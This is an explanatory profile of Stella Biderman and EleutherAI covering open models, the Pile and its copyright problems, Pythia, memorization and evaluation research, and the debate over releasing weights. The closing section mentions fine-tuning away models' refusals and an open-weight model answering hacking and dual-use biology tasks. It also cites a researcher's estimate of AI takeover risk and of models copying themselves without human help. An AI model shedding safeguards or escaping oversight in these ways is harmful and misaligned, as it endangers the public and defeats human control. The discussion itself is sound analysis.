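# Stella Biderman on open models, open research and the risks of open-weight AI

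## Biderman, EleutherAI and the models and datasets they released

Stella Biderman is a machine learning researcher and the executive director of EleutherAI, a non-profit institute that trains language models and releases them for free, along with training data and software for testing them. A language model is a program that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Biderman argues that people outside the large AI companies need to be able to examine how such models work internally, and most of her work since 2020 has gone into providing models they can examine.

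She holds degrees in mathematics and philosophy from the University of Chicago and a master's in computer science from the Georgia Institute of Technology, according to *Stella Biderman*, an author page from the publisher Manning. With Alex Churchill and Austin Herrick, she proved that the card game Magic: The Gathering is Turing complete, meaning that players can set up a game whose forced moves carry out any computation a computer can. She joined the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton as a data scientist, working with a group that advised US government agencies on mathematics and modelling. She became interested in language models in 2020, when OpenAI presented GPT-3, and persuaded her managers that the field would matter. Booz Allen's *Making AI Research Transparent and Accessible* (2023) describes her as a lead scientist there while she was already running EleutherAI, partly during working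 hours and with the firm's approval. She still heads the institute, according to EleutherAI's *Staff* page.

### From a chat server to a research institute

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and wrote far more fluently than earlier models. OpenAI did not release it and at first let only selected researchers use it. In July 2020 Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a server on Discord, a chat platform, for people who wanted to build an equivalent and publish it. A year later, EleutherAI (2021) called the effort a "little hobby project" and admitted that its members had not expected to get very far. Biderman was not a founder, but she was the second author of the group's first major paper, and by January 2021 she was announcing its agreements with suppliers.

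The group had no formal membership, and anyone could join the server, read the project channels and offer help. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, a paper Biderman co-wrote, credit this arrangement with drawing in software engineers and hobbyists who had no research background, some of whom were leading projects within weeks. They also describe drawbacks. Volunteers drifted away from unfinished work, and outsiders could publish an idea from the server without crediting anyone. Members could think hard before releasing a model, but they could not scrutinize every conversation as carefully, and some conversations might contain information better kept private.

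Computing was the largest expense in EleutherAI's work, and the group got most of it as gifts. The first models ran on TPUs, Google's AI chips, which Google lends to researchers through its TPU Research Cloud. In January 2021 Biderman announced that CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, would supply enough graphics processors to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave prominently, make a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. "No money is being exchanged in either direction," she wrote. CoreWeave had commercial reasons to help. Biderman said it wanted to break what she called Microsoft's monopoly, and its hosting service offered the resulting model a week before the public could download it.

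By mid-2022 the volunteer arrangement was failing. Leahy and Black had left to found Conjecture, a company working on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and Gao and another leading contributor, Ben Wang, had gone to OpenAI. EleutherAI wrote in its second retrospective that this period was an identity crisis, and that it was hard to keep people when the work paid nothing but taught them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Biderman also had offers from language model companies, but she spent that summer drafting a plan for a non-profit institute. EleutherAI incorporated as one in early 2023. According to its launch announcement, more than twenty regular contributors were doing research full time, with Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit in charge.

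The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists the backers at that point: the image-model company Stability AI, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, the cloud providers CoreWeave and Lambda, the design company Canva, and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Several of these businesses gain when good models are free to download, which is relevant to EleutherAI's arguments for releasing them but doesn't make those arguments wrong. Biderman's written statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, also describes a publicly funded grant of time on the supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which EleutherAI shared with the Canadian institute Mila and the German non-profit LAION. EleutherAI now counts 15 full- and part-time staff, fewer than when the institute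 launched.

### What "open" means

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of making a language model. In this stage, the model learns to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. Each prediction slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it learns, and the final weights are all anyone needs to run or change the model. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, for example to make it follow instructions or write in a certain style. It costs a small fraction as much as pretraining, so someone who has the weights can alter a model they could never have afforded to build.

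Outsiders' access to a model depends on which of these pieces the developer releases. A closed model, like GPT-3, stays on the developer's computers, and outsiders send it text and read its output. With an open-weight model, they can download the weights, run the model privately, examine its internal workings and fine-tune it, but they may not know what text it was trained on. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, and usually with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers can then investigate whether a striking answer appeared in the training data and when the model learned it.

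Biderman uses "open source" to mean something close to fully open. In her Senate statement she wrote that evaluation code, training data and experimental setup must all be available for scrutiny, "which means open source", and she complained about companies that publish their final models but keep the training details private. She had used the term more loosely in an earlier paper, on GPT-NeoX-20B, in 2022. She and her co-authors called Meta's FairSeq models "open source" there, but a page later regretted that the developers had not released the training data.

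### GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI's first models, GPT-Neo, had 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The members thought of them as practice for something far larger, and Black told the server in March 2021 that the weights had been "sitting around on our hard drives for ages". Black is the first of five authors on the GPT-Neo code and Biderman is the last. The larger model had about a sixty-fifth as many parameters as GPT-3, but the largest public model of this type before it had only 1.5 billion. The release included a notebook that let people fine-tune the models on their own text. By July, users had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times.

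GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, followed in June 2021. Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki built it using new software that Wang had written to use the TPUs more efficiently. Biderman is not among the model's authors. Wang claimed that GPT-J performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, one of several smaller versions that OpenAI had trained alongside the full-size model. Later tests confirmed this.

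The CoreWeave agreement was for GPT-NeoX-20B, the project in which Biderman had the largest part. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) name Black as lead developer and Biderman as lead scientist and project manager. She also worked on the training infrastructure, the scaling experiments and the evaluations. The team trained the model on 96 of Nvidia's A100 processors for about 1,830 hours. On 9 February 2022 they released the weights under a permissive licence, along with the code for training and testing. The training data was already public. The paper also reports a coding mistake in the model's architecture. The team noticed it too late to restart training, but later small-scale tests suggested it was harmless.

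The team also saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. According to EleutherAI's second retrospective, it offered these partly trained checkpoints to anyone who asked and received "zero serious requests". In 2022 most users wanted a good model to run, and demand for the other ingredients of a fully open model came later.

Phang and colleagues write that each of these models was the largest of its kind that the public could download when it appeared, except for an 11-billion-parameter model that performed worse than much smaller ones. Black and colleagues used EleutherAI's own testing software to compare GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B with the largest FairSeq model and two versions of GPT-3. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models saw no worked examples first. The sizes of the two GPT-3 models are estimates, since OpenAI had not confirmed them.

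| Test | GPT-J (6B) | GPT-NeoX (20B) | FairSeq (13B) | GPT-3 Curie (6.7B) | GPT-3 DaVinci (175B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.3 | 72.0 | 70.9 | 69.3 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag (most plausible continuation) | 51.8 | 53.5 | 55.4 | 50.5 | 59.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 75.2 | 77.9 | 76.9 | 76.7 | 79.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 17.0 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 19.6 | 40.9 |
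| ARC Challenge (school science) | 34.0 | 38.0 | 34.5 | 33.4 | 43.5 |

GPT-NeoX-20B was clearly the best public model overall, ahead of FairSeq on 22 of 32 evaluations and behind on four, but it fell short of the full GPT-3. The gap with GPT-3 was widest on trivia, where size helps a model store facts. EleutherAI's models did unusually well at arithmetic, and they gained more than the FairSeq models did from seeing five worked examples first. Black and colleagues could not afford to run the same five-example tests on GPT-3, so how it would have compared is partly guesswork.

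Black and colleagues also warned against drawing strong conclusions from the arithmetic results. Other researchers had found that GPT-J was better at sums that appeared more often in its training text, which suggests that it was partly recalling answers. Black and colleagues expected the same of FairSeq and GPT-3 but could not check, because outsiders could not search those models' training data.

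By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B had lost its lead. EleutherAI counted five larger public models, the biggest as large as GPT-3, and two of the same size as its own. Biderman also contributed to wider collaborations, including BigScience, the international workshop that produced the multilingual model BLOOM, and VQGAN-CLIP, an early method for making images from text. EleutherAI concluded that researchers no longer depended on it for large models and turned to studying them, starting with Pythia, a set of models designed for research on how training works.

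### The Pile and its datasheet

EleutherAI released the Pile, the dataset it used to train GPT-Neo, on New Year's Day 2021, three months before the model came out. It contains 825 gibibytes of mostly English text. Leo Gao led the project, and Biderman was the paper's second author. Developers at the time took most of their text from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, much of it junk. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) expected more varied text to produce a better model, so they combined 22 sources, including 14 datasets they had assembled or extended themselves.

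Filtered web pages make up 18 per cent of the Pile, biomedical papers from PubMed Central 14 per cent, and a collection of books called Books3 12 per cent. The next largest sources are web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, scientific preprints, computer code, American court opinions, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange. Smaller sources include patents, film subtitles and European Parliament debates, and the smallest is the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron, at about 0.14 per cent. The team repeated the sources it rated highly, so one pass through the Pile includes Wikipedia three times.

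To test the bet, they trained three identical 1.3-billion-parameter models on samples of about 40 gigabytes each: one from the Pile, one from raw Common Crawl, and one from CC-100, a cleaned-up version of Common Crawl. They then measured the average number of bits each model needed to encode a byte of unseen text from the Pile, with fewer bits meaning better prediction. The Pile model needed 0.94, the raw Common Crawl model 1.13 and the CC-100 model 1.33. This test favours the Pile model because the test text came from the same sources as its training text. Results on two outside tests were more mixed. The Pile model predicted Wikipedia articles much better than the other two, but on LAMBADA it and the CC-100 model both scored about 50 per cent.

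Gao and colleagues thought that no creators of a dataset for very large language models had yet documented one seriously. In machine learning, a datasheet is a standard set of questions about where a dataset came from, what is in it and who might object to it. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) answered these questions source by source in *Datasheet for the Pile*, sometimes bluntly. They had "no idea" how old the film subtitles were. No ethics board had reviewed the project, because EleutherAI did not have one. They also wrote that Books3 consisted almost entirely of copyrighted works.

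### The trouble with Books3

Books3 came from Bibliotik, a private site whose members shared files of books. Shawn Presser, a programmer and one of the Pile's authors, had turned a copy of its contents into a dataset, which an archive site called The Eye hosted. Gao and colleagues wanted Books3 because whole books teach a model to keep track of a subject over hundreds of pages, and it was far larger than their other book collections. The writers had not agreed to any of this. In the Pile paper, Gao and colleagues grade each source by whether the text was public, whether its use respected its site's terms, and whether the writers had consented. Books3 passes only the first test, and they concede that the site hosting it had no authority from the rights holders to post the books.

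Gao and colleagues defended the copying as fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. They read the Supreme Court's 1984 Sony decision as treating non-commercial copying as fair by default. They argued that their use was transformative because nobody would read a novel in the form the Pile stores it, and nobody could train a model on the novel in its original form. They also argued that copying entire books was acceptable because their purpose required it. Their moral argument was that including the files did little further harm, since the files already circulated widely.

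The non-commercial argument covers EleutherAI's own training runs, but anyone could download the Pile for free, and the developers of Jurassic-1, a commercial model, confirmed to EleutherAI that they had used it. Distributing copies of the books is also a separate act from training on them. The Pile paper drew this distinction and noted how little attention the field paid to it. The moral argument would excuse redistributing almost anything that someone else had already pirated.

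*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) records takedowns of the Pile under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law through which rights holders can get hosts to remove infringing copies. It does not identify which component prompted the complaints, though Books3 was the most exposed. Authors could object to the Pile because EleutherAI had published its contents, but they had much less evidence against a company that trained on similar books without disclosing it. This gave developers an incentive to keep their training data secret, and Biderman told the Senate forum that "openness is a liability" for this reason. She wrote that every month she spoke to another organisation that wanted to disclose more but held back because the law was unclear.

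### The Common Pile

One solution is to use only text that its owners have agreed to share. In January 2025 EleutherAI and Mozilla published recommendations from 30 specialists for building such datasets, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Stella Biderman* page. The Common Pile followed in June. Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester and Colin Raffel led it, and Biderman is one of more than twenty co-authors.

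They accepted two kinds of text. The first is in the public domain, such as American federal documents and, in the United States, books published before 1929. The second has a licence that meets the Open Definition 2.1, which requires the owner to let anyone access, use, change and share the work for any purpose. These licences include permissive software licences like MIT's and the Creative Commons licences that require only credit, or credit and the same licence on adaptations. They excluded text under Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations.

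Licence labels are often wrong, which made the work slow. People repost copyrighted material under licences they have no right to grant, a practice the paper calls licence laundering, and the team dropped whole sources when it could not be confident that the label came from the owner. For web pages, the team searched Common Crawl for Creative Commons markers and then checked the thousand largest sites by hand, because a marker may apply only to a photograph on the page and not to the text. The team also did not rely on licences that cover a collection but not the documents in it. EleutherAI had put such a licence, the MIT licence, on the original Pile, which contained many books by other people.

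They collected about 8 terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources. The collection was roughly nine times the size of the Pile and, as far as they knew, the largest of its kind. It includes scientific papers, code, court decisions, patents going back to 1782, and transcripts of more than 470,000 hours of YouTube video from hand-picked channels.

Kandpal and colleagues then tested how well a model could learn from the Common Pile. They trained small, otherwise identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on equal amounts of text from different datasets. The model trained on a cleaned and rebalanced version of the Common Pile beat those trained on three earlier openly licensed collections on every test, and it beat the one trained on the original Pile on most. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered set of unlicensed web pages, still did best on most tests. The Common Pile model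 led on academic and scientific knowledge but did clearly worse than the models trained on unlicensed web datasets on HellaSwag, PIQA and another test of common sense. Kandpal and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the tests' reliance on knowledge of hobbies, sports, tutorials and personal blogs, because people who write about such things rarely attach an open licence.

The same pattern held at full size. Comma v0.1 is a pair of models with 7 billion parameters each, one trained on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The first beat models of the same size and training compute that were trained on unlicensed text, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half the tests. It was especially good at code but lagged on HellaSwag and PIQA. The second was competitive with Llama 2, but to reach two trillion tokens the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, and they doubt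 that this was the best use of the data.

That repetition points to the harder limit, which is the supply of openly licensed text. The models Comma matched date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba of about the same size, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and beat Comma on most tests. Kandpal and colleagues say, fairly, that nobody can reliably compare models trained on such different amounts of text. Still, developers now routinely train on much more text than the Common Pile can supply. It has shown that openly licensed text is good enough, token for token, but whether there is enough of it remains an open question.

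An open licence also does not completely settle the question of consent. Many authors chose their licences before anyone was training language models on such text, and the paper acknowledges that a licence does not prove the copyright owner had this use in mind. Most of the Creative Commons licences it accepts also require credit. The dataset can include the authors' names, but nobody yet knows how to trace a model's answer back to the people whose writing shaped it.

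## Her case that AI research needs open models, data and tests

Biderman put her case for open research to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum in 2023. She wrote that many of the most pressing questions about AI concern making the technology work properly and for everyone, and that outsiders can answer them only if they can examine what went into a model. With a fully open model, they can search the training data for a writer's work or for the source of an answer, and study the social biases in the text. Nobody outside the company can do this with a closed model. Biderman wrote that researchers also need the data to learn what makes a model more likely to reproduce long passages of its training text, and whether it can work out scientific facts that the text never states.

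She told the forum that questions about reliability and control are "very easy to answer" when a model is open, but that is too strong. Searching the training data for a passage is easy, but her own work on memorization shows that explaining how the data produced a behaviour is hard even with everything available.

Biderman also disputed the view that the size of modern models has made open researchers irrelevant. She wrote that the key components of every large language model came from people who released their work openly, many of them at universities and non-profits. One of her examples, the transformer, is the design behind nearly all language models and came mostly from Google. This is good evidence for publishing research, but a company can publish a method and still keep its models closed. Biderman asked for public money to buy computing time. She wrote that no American university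 had trained a model with 20 billion parameters or more, while five institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had.

### Minerva and Llemma

Her main example of how secrecy harms research was Minerva, a language model for mathematics that Google announced in June 2022 and never released. Google and several academics then built Baldur, a model for formal proofs, on top of it. The academics lost access to Baldur when the project ended. When Biderman mentioned at a National Academies workshop that EleutherAI was reproducing Minerva, a dozen academics came up afterwards to thank her.

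The result was Llemma, which Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released with its training data and code. Biderman is one of the nine authors. The team continued pretraining Code Llama, Meta's open-weight model for programming, on a new collection of scientific papers, mathematical web pages and code. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt. The Minerva figures are Google's own, since nobody else could run the model.

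| Model | School word problems (GSM8k) | High-school competition problems (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| Llemma 7B | 36.4 | 18.0 |
| Minerva 8B | 16.2 | 14.1 |
| Llemma 34B | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| Minerva 62B | 52.4 | 27.6 |
| Minerva 540B | 58.8 | 33.6 |

Llemma did better than Minerva at a similar size, but Google's largest model was still well ahead.

Publishing the data also let the team check whether the test questions were in Llemma's training data. They searched the web pages and code for any run of 30 tokens that also appeared in the MATH test, and found matches for about 7 per cent of the problems. They read 100 of the matching web pages, and half contained the correct final answer. Yet Llemma 34B did no better on the problems with a match. On the hardest level it solved 6.1 per cent of them and 6.4 per cent of the others. The check has a large gap, though, because the team could search only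 the text they had added themselves. Code Llama is built on Llama 2, and Meta has not disclosed what Llama 2 was trained on.

Because Google kept its mathematics model Minerva private, researchers elsewhere had no comparable model to study or improve for sixteen months. Biderman thought Minerva could have had a substantial impact on scientific practice, but its scores make that doubtful, since even the largest version failed two thirds of the competition problems on a single attempt.

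### Pythia

Llemma showed that outsiders could build something close to a closed model. Pythia is a better test of Biderman's central claim, because its experiments would have been impossible without the data and checkpoints. She conceived and led the project, and Hailey Schoelkopf trained the models.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicate documents. Within each set, every model trained on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens in all, so researchers can compare sizes without differences in the data affecting the results. The team saved 154 checkpoints of every model: one before training began, ten during the first 512 steps, and one every thousand steps. They also released a program that reconstructs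 the exact text used at each step. They retrained all 16 models after finding small inconsistencies in how they had trained the first versions.

One experiment concerned gender bias. Models pick up stereotypes from their training text, but comparing models trained on two different datasets cannot show which feature of the text is responsible, because the datasets differ in many ways. To isolate one feature, Biderman and colleagues took a checkpoint with 7 per cent of training left and repeated that last stretch on the same text in the same order, changing only masculine pronouns to feminine ones. They did this at four model sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and also tried repeating the last 21 per cent with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

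They measured the effect with WinoBias, a test made up of sentences about people in different occupations. In one example, a mover asks a librarian where the books are, and the model has to choose "him" or "her" to replace "the librarian". A model with no bias would choose the stereotyped pronoun half the time. Retraining lowered the rate of stereotyped choices at every model size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model switched from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. A second test, CrowS-Pairs, also showed less bias, especially in the larger models, which had been more biased before retraining. Retraining hardly reduced the models' general ability to predict text.

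This is direct evidence that the pronouns in late training data affect the finished model's bias, but the method is not yet a way to produce an unbiased model, since the largest one overshot. The CrowS-Pairs scores also jumped around during training, and the team could not tell whether the model or the test was unstable.

Another worry is that results from a single training run might be due to chance. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs with different random starting points and data orders, giving ten runs at each of five model sizes. The results were largely stable across runs, with some exceptions.

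### Predicting what a model will memorize

Memorization matters when the training text contains something private, such as a medical record. Before paying for a large training run, a developer would like to know whether the finished model will be able to recite that text. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) used Pythia to test whether this can be predicted with less compute, either from what a smaller model memorizes or from what the large model has memorized partway through training.

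They gave the model 32 tokens from its training data and had it continue with the most probable token at each step. If the next 32 tokens matched the original exactly, they counted the passage as memorized. Testing all the text would have taken too much computation, so they used only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence.

They judged each forecast by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of passages flagged by the low-compute model that the finished 12-billion-parameter model memorized. Recall is the share of the passages memorized by the finished model that the low-compute model had flagged. A developer worried about leaks needs high recall, because a missed passage could mean paying for a model that recites someone's private data.

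| Model used for the forecast | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70M, fully trained | 95.6 | 19.7 |
| 1.4B, fully trained | 92.6 | 55.4 |
| 6.9B, fully trained | 88.4 | 79.5 |
| 12B, 16% trained | 91.8 | 50.0 |
| 12B, 58% trained | 91.1 | 71.1 |
| 12B, 86% trained | 94.3 | 91.6 |

If a small model memorized a passage, the large one almost always did too. But the small models missed many of the passages the large one memorized, and the partly trained model reached high recall only after most of the money had been spent. An early draft reported much higher recall for the partly trained models because of an error in the analysis code. The published version corrects the figures and thanks three readers from outside the team for identifying errors in the results.

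In a later paper, Biderman and different co-authors wrote that this study had found checkpoints to be better predictors than smaller finished models. The corrected numbers don't support that as a general rule. Training the 12B model 58 per cent of the way takes about as much compute as training the 6.9B model completely, and the smaller model had the higher recall. The partly trained large model did better only when the compute budget was below about 1 per cent of that needed for full training.

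Other researchers have since used Pythia to revise the early findings. In the original Pythia paper, the team expected models to memorize more of the text they read late in training, but found memorized passages spread evenly through the data and concluded that order made little difference. Biderman now accepts that later work overturned this result and confirmed the original expectation. However, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), one of the studies she cites, found that the immediate effect of reading a passage was stronger early in training than late. The two findings are compatible if models forget much of what they learned early.

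A follow-up paper, *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), distinguishes between reciting text that appears many times in the data, reconstructing text that follows a predictable pattern, and recalling rarer passages. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that memorized and other passages differed most clearly, on average, as early as halfway through training. By then the model could recite almost half of the passages it would eventually memorize. It had yet to memorize the rest, so a developer could not safely rely on a clean result at that point.

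### How a test produces a score

Biderman told the Senate forum that testing code should be published, partly because papers sometimes report different scores for the same model on the same test. EleutherAI's testing software, the lm-evaluation-harness, is free and runs many tests on many models. The way it handles multiple-choice questions shows how much a score depends on decisions that readers rarely see.

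A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score an answer, the harness adds it to the end of the question and looks up the probability the model gave to each of the answer's tokens. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities together:

log P(answer | question) = Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens of the answer)

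The simplest rule picks the answer with the highest total, but this favours short answers because each extra token usually lowers the total. EleutherAI therefore reports a second score that divides the total by the answer's length in bytes, roughly its number of characters. Here is an invented example for the question "What causes ocean tides?"

| Answer | Length in bytes | Total log-probability | Log-probability per byte |
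|---|---|---|---|
| The wind | 8 | −4.0 | −0.50 |
| The pull of the Moon's gravity | 30 | −9.0 | −0.30 |

The first rule picks "The wind", because −4.0 is higher than −9.0. The second picks the Moon, because −0.30 is higher than −0.50. The same model therefore gets the question wrong under the first rule and right under the second. Dividing by length isn't always better, since it can favour a long wrong answer made of predictable words.

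The way a question is presented also affects a model's score. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compares two common formats on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. In the first, the model is given only the question, and the harness scores the full text of each answer. In the second, the model is also given a lettered list of answers and must pick a letter. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 38.0 per cent with the first format and 26.6 per cent with the second, which is close to guessing. Mixtral, a newer model, did better with the second format, scoring 81.3 per cent compared with 56.7 per cent with the first. Biderman and colleagues remark that if the lettered format had been standard earlier, they might have concluded that the Pile was "garbage".

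EleutherAI's own software caused one of the best-known disputes over scores. In 2023 users noticed that Meta's LLaMA did much worse on a public leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the discrepancy to differences between three programs for running MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The largest LLaMA scored 63.6 per cent with the test creators' program, 63.7 with Stanford's and 48.8 with EleutherAI's. With EleutherAI's program, it also ranked below a model that it beat with the other two. EleutherAI's program compared the probabilities of whole answers, while the test creators' program compared only those of the letters A to D. Contributors then changed EleutherAI's program to match the test creators' version. Outsiders were able to find and fix the problem because the code was open.

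Closed models make such checks harder. Many companies let outsiders see a model's text but not the probabilities behind it, so the scoring method above won't work. When companies offer no access at all, they "grade their own homework", as Biderman and colleagues put it, because theirs are the only numbers available.

They first recommend that researchers publish their exact testing code. Researchers should also publish every prompt and explain how they chose it, and the field should agree on standards for what to report. Scores should come with margins of error because some tests have few questions. HumanEval, a popular programming test, has 164, and a small lead can disappear when someone runs it again. They also want tests that resemble real use, and they want researchers to read the model's answers before drawing conclusions from the total score.

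Publishing a test's code makes its scores reproducible, but Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes the test easier to game. Some developers fine-tuned their models to match the public leaderboard's format, including the separators the harness used, without making the models more capable.

### Explaining behaviour in training

Beyond calling for access, Biderman has recently argued for more research into the causes of models' problems. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue that AI researchers spend too much effort correcting finished models and too little finding out why the problems arose. The title refers to film crews leaving mistakes on set for editors to repair. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men when users asked for a chief executive, so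 OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests. This made the pictures more varied but left the model's bias unchanged.

Studying only the finished model can also mislead researchers. Some had hoped to understand neural networks through neurons that respond to just one category of input. Later experiments found that these neurons harmed performance. A study of the training process explained them as leftovers from its early stages, which nobody could have learned from the final weights alone.

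Biderman and colleagues propose judging progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties before training ends, change course when training is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. Prediction already works well for one quantity, the model's average error in guessing the next token, which developers can forecast from the model's size and computing budget. Design is much further off. For example, no known training method reliably makes an image generator draw women in each profession as often as they hold those jobs in real life, and matching the proportion of women in the training pictures is not enough. The Pythia pronoun experiment also fell short of design, because it showed which way the bias would move but not how much text to change.

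They also respond to people who think the field can manage without such theories. Some safety researchers say developers are deploying models now and cannot wait for a deeper understanding. Biderman and her colleagues agree that quick fixes are often necessary, but blame reliance on them for recurring failures. Others expect AI systems to take over research and find better training methods whether or not humans understand them. Biderman and her colleagues reply that this would produce better models faster but leave their failures poorly understood. That is a fair warning about research aimed only at higher scores, but automated researchers could also run the training studies that Biderman wants.

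Some recent evidence suggests that the approach is practical. In June 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, described a way to forecast the side effects of preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire checks the examples before training and identifies those likely to cause unwanted behaviour. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit that publishes its models' training data and code, reports that Goodfire used those materials to trace unwanted behaviour in a model. Both organisations are describing their own work, but this is the kind of prediction and correction that Biderman and colleagues call for.

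### Small models and closed laboratories

The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Qwen3 8B, itself a small model, was trained on 120 times as many. Pythia also had none of the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Findings about it may therefore be weak evidence about the most capable systems.

Biderman's own results support this objection. The Pythia team tested whether models did better at multiplication when the numbers appeared often in their training text. Early in training, the 12-billion-parameter model, given four worked examples, was 13 percentage points more accurate on the most common numbers than on the rarest. By the end, the gap was 76 points. In the one-billion-parameter model, it grew only from 8 points to 13, so someone studying that model would have missed most of the effect. Likewise, in the memorization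 study, small models did not memorize most of what the large one did.

Some findings do carry over. Biderman and colleagues cite research showing that the broad mechanisms inside models stay consistent across sizes and stages of training, even though the neurons involved change. Researchers have to test case by case how far this holds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review Biderman co-wrote, says public checkpoints have made systematic studies of training possible. Researchers lack a recent, much larger model with the same kinds of records.

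Closed laboratories have those records for their own models and have done important work with them. The 2026 paper's main success story about training is the discovery by Anthropic researchers that induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, form abruptly early in training. The paper's best example of successful prediction, forecasting a model's error from its size and budget, owes much to OpenAI and DeepMind. So good research on training requires access to the data and checkpoints, which a company's own staff have without a public release.

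Outsiders need access to check the results. Other researchers could revise Biderman's findings on memorization because they had the same models and the same text. They usually cannot check a closed laboratory's account of its training runs. A company could let selected outsiders examine its data and checkpoints without publishing them, which would answer part of her complaint. But Biderman told the Senate forum that audits by company-approved outsiders were not enough, and the academics who worked on Baldur found that a company can withdraw such access when a project ends.

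## The case against releasing weights, and her replies

The access that lets outsiders check a company's claims also gives them what they need to misuse its model. A company running a closed model can monitor what people ask of it, block a user or switch the model off. It loses these powers when it publishes the weights, because people can run copies on their own computers and keep sharing them after the company takes the original down. They can also fine-tune the model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), which Biderman co-wrote, accepts all these points and calls release irreversible. She and her critics disagree about how much harm follows and how much safer closed models are.

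Some open-weight models hardly refuse anything to begin with. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve either medicine or weapons. It refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in ability, but Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The result partly reflects Z.ai's choices, since another developer could train an open-weight model to refuse, though only until someone fine-tuned the refusals away.

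### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

In May 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that making models with that ability free to download would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping them closed and well guarded. This is an average over many possible years, in most of which no such disaster happens. It comes mainly from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people.

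Greenblatt puts that added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. A chance of exactly 0.1 per cent would give 30,000 expected deaths, so his total requires either a chance nearer 0.3 per cent or some weight on much deadlier pandemics. He stresses that the estimate is very uncertain and depends on how many moderately competent bioterrorists there are. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of release are that large.

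Yet he concludes that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm. He puts the chance of AI systems taking control from humans at roughly 30 per cent, and thinks open weights reduce it by letting researchers outside the companies examine and retrain capable models, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He calls release "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit and would not campaign for it, but he thinks people worried about AI takeover should not campaign against it either. He adds that the case for release would be much weaker if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

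He thinks releasing weights will probably be harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. Testing whether a model refuses questions about viruses gives little information about either ability.

One reader of the post objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1, and mostly studied much smaller ones. If so, developers could keep the largest models closed with little harm to safety research. Another reader replied that researchers did use Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama and would move to bigger models over time. Biderman's own work supports both sides. Pythia's models, which have 12 billion parameters or fewer, have been very useful to researchers, but the largest showed effects that the smaller ones did not.

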